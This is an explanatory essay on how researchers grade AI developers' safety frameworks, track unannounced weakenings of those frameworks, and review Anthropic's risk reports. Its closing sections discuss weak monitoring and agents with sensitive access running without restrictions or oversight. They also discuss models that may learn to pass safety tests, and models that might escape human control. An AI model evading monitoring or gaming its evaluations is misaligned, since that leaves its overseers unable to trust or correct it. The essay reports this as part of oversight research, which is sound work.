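High scores also need careful interpretation, because a point shows only that a company did something that fits the promise, which it might have done anyway. All 16 companies earned a point for describing what their models can do, but companies also do this to advertise. The researchers gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

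### Grading frameworks and transparency

A company can easily keep a weak promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore graded the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

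Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and accept that a young industry would fall short of it. A fairer comparison is with what other developers have already promised. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on specifying how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks, for example, rule out "severe" harm without defining the term, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

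Stelling and colleagues also report that some companies did not do what they had promised. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had promised to publish a framework and had not done so. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left the limits out. The draft was not a commitment, but the removal of its limits is a good reason for outsiders to keep old versions of these frameworks.

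Outsiders need information to check whether companies keep their promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their products. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

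The fall is real, but the averages probably exaggerate it. The researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the improvement in 2024 also came from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to write reports for the Index, and the companies disclosed new information in them. In 2025, some important companies did not submit a report.

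New companies can't explain the whole decline, because Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Harder questions might explain part of those drops, so the clearest evidence of a retreat comes from companies that have stopped publishing information they used to disclose. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

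The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing the rankings will shame the worst performers into improving but will not change what the rest do.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains and note that it rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Meta is one point ahead in their own results. They attribute the difference to their own focus on written commitments, where Meta is more explicit, while other assessments also count things like safety research.

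| Scorecard | What it grades | Typical score | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 White House commitments | 53% (average) | Researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford |
| Stelling and colleagues | Strength of written safety frameworks | 18% (median) | SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management |
| Wan and colleagues | What companies disclose | 40 out of 100 (average) | Researchers at several US universities |

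The graders have connections of their own. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both university studies. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the Index team had settled that year's scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions. A Stanford fellowship paid for Bommasani's work on the White House study, and he was separately involved in the EU's code of practice. None of this discredits the results, especially as all three teams published their criteria, but the field is small and the Future of Life Institute also campaigns.

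### Tracing the edits

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but that grade went out of date in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied what happens to individual promises when a company revises its policy, and whether the company tells readers about the changes.

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had revised theirs at least once. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them, including some that first appeared in the newer version.

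A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company, from "must" down to "may"
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

New wording with the same force doesn't count. Neither does a corrected spelling.

Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu classified the change as announced if someone reading only that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partly announced if the account mentioned only the general area or left out the direction, and silent if it didn't mention even the area.

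The "silent revision rate" has a strict and a lenient form:

**Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes**

**Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes**

Of the 392 material changes in Zhu's results, companies announced 36%, partly announced 34% and left 30% unmentioned. The strict rate counts both partly announced and unmentioned changes, which gives 64%. The lenient rate counts only unmentioned changes, which gives 30%. These results come from the eight pairs for which the company published some account. xAI published none for any of its four revisions.

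In February 2026, Microsoft revised its framework and only partly announced one of the changes. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and it changed this to at least every twelve months. Its list of changes described this as "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader would know that the timing had changed but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum frequency.

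OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped the company's commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The new text has only a clause that lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside evaluators, and the revision's twelve-item list of changes omits the difference.

### Which way the promises moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The same was true of 30 of the 32 changes in OpenAI's revision and 56 of the 60 in Anthropic's move to version 3.0. Google DeepMind's latest revision, by contrast, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

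The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up about 48% of all material changes when those additions are included. Companies loosened many of their old promises while making new ones, but counting the changes doesn't measure whether the new promises are worth as much as the old, since a promise to publish a report, for example, doesn't replace a promise to stop training.

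Companies were also less likely to announce weakenings clearly. On the strict measure, they failed to do so for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look responsible will describe what it adds more readily than what it loosens.

The lenient measure supports that idea much less. Companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely unmentioned. They pointed readers to the changed area about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened a promise. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a danger level partly by AI progress at about twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and called the new definitions "sharpened" in its announcement.

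### How far to trust the count

No person other than Zhu checked the coding independently. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass and did all the repeat checks, although Anthropic's framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, so an error of judgement in the rules would affect all the coding.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, because many changes that had looked silent turned out to have a vague mention somewhere. Two other Claude models that coded a sample also disagreed with Zhu fairly often about whether an announcement was partial or full. It is safe to conclude that companies clearly announce well under half of their changes, but how many they hide completely is much less certain.

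Counting changed sections of a document instead of individual commitments also lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has measured how often companies in other industries revise their safety policies without announcing it, so we can't call AI developers unusually secretive on this evidence.

### Revision as honest learning

Developers can reasonably defend changing their frameworks. They wrote the first ones in 2023 about dangers that no model yet posed, and they probably got some things wrong. Anthropic's old policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 dropped that trigger and introduced risk reports every three to six months. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but an engineer could reasonably prefer regular reports to a rule based on a rough measure of computing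 power.

A company could even weaken a promise because it had learned that the promise was unrealistic. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Meta listed its change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for models that cross its high-risk threshold. Readers may dislike both decisions, but they can debate them because the companies disclosed them.

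Honest learning explains why companies change their promises and weaken some of them, but not why a company would leave those changes out of its own account. Zhu's more charitable explanation is that the people who write these accounts describe the main themes of a revision and overlook changes to individual sentences. That is plausible for Anthropic's version 3.0, whose very long explanation omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

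Companies can make their changes visible with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the markings showed all five material changes, including two that the company's written summaries had not clearly announced. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest revision.

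### What legal duties changed

Law has begun to shape these documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect. Zhu reports that the framework's section on updates follows the statute almost word for word.

| Text | What sets off the duty | Deadline | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A material modification | 30 days | The new framework and a justification, in public |
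| Anthropic's compliance framework | Any material update | 30 days | A list of changes with justifications |
| EU code of practice | Any update | Five business days | The new framework, with a list of how and why it changed, sent to the AI Office |

The California law very likely produced this part of the document, given the shared deadline and the date of publication. Anthropic went slightly further than the statute by promising a list of changes as well as a justification. It has since withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't compare the texts.

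The new duties do not seem to have made revisions clearer. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five that came later. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law made matters worse. It may not have helped because a company can justify a revision in general terms, and neither California nor the EU code requires it to list each promise it changed.

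Legal minimums may also lead companies to weaken their promises. Microsoft had promised more frequent discussions of its framework, but changed the interval to every twelve months, citing "regulatory obligations". The EU code requires companies to assess their frameworks at least that often.

Liability similarly tempts companies to promise less. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework but sets no minimum standard for that framework, so a precise promise is riskier to publish than a vague one. Anthropic's earlier policy described independent security testing by "industry-renowned" experts. The nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework, which states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This one example can't establish that liability was the reason for the change.

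### An outside test of a safety claim

All these studies rely on published text, but checking whether a company's statement about safety is true requires examining the evidence behind it. METR, the research group that helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, has done this several times for Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible".

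In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's criticism apparently led Anthropic to revise its argument, an effect that no scorecard can be shown to have had.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the faults Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It also argues that severe unknown faults are very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from other faults. Anthropic concluded from these and other claims that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

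Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This support is uncomfortable for Anthropic because the company is working to make its models more capable, which would remove the protection METR relied on most.

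The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that no study of published documents could have reached.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their test as "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers have only METR's word that a harsher verdict would also have been published.

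Anthropic gave METR much greater access for two reviews published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July. However, it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Anthropic revised its policy on 8 July, including its threshold for automated research. Its compliance framework lists the threshold as "revised" without specifying whether the company raised or lowered it. The revision may well have been an improvement, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the main policy. But a threshold is a less reliable warning if the company changes it while its models are approaching it.

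METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a drawback of greater access. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate worry, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose the removals, but readers still can't check its reasoning.

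Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with also disclosing alarming things that it had no duty to disclose. They include a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

Cotra (2026), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on the tests may simply have learned to pass them. An auditor can therefore judge whether a company's argument is persuasive, but not whether the company has met a standard.

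Some developers have published claims that an outsider could test. xAI's policy once required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying, before it could be deployed. This was a low bar, but anyone with access to the model could have checked whether it was met. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk, without publishing an explanation.
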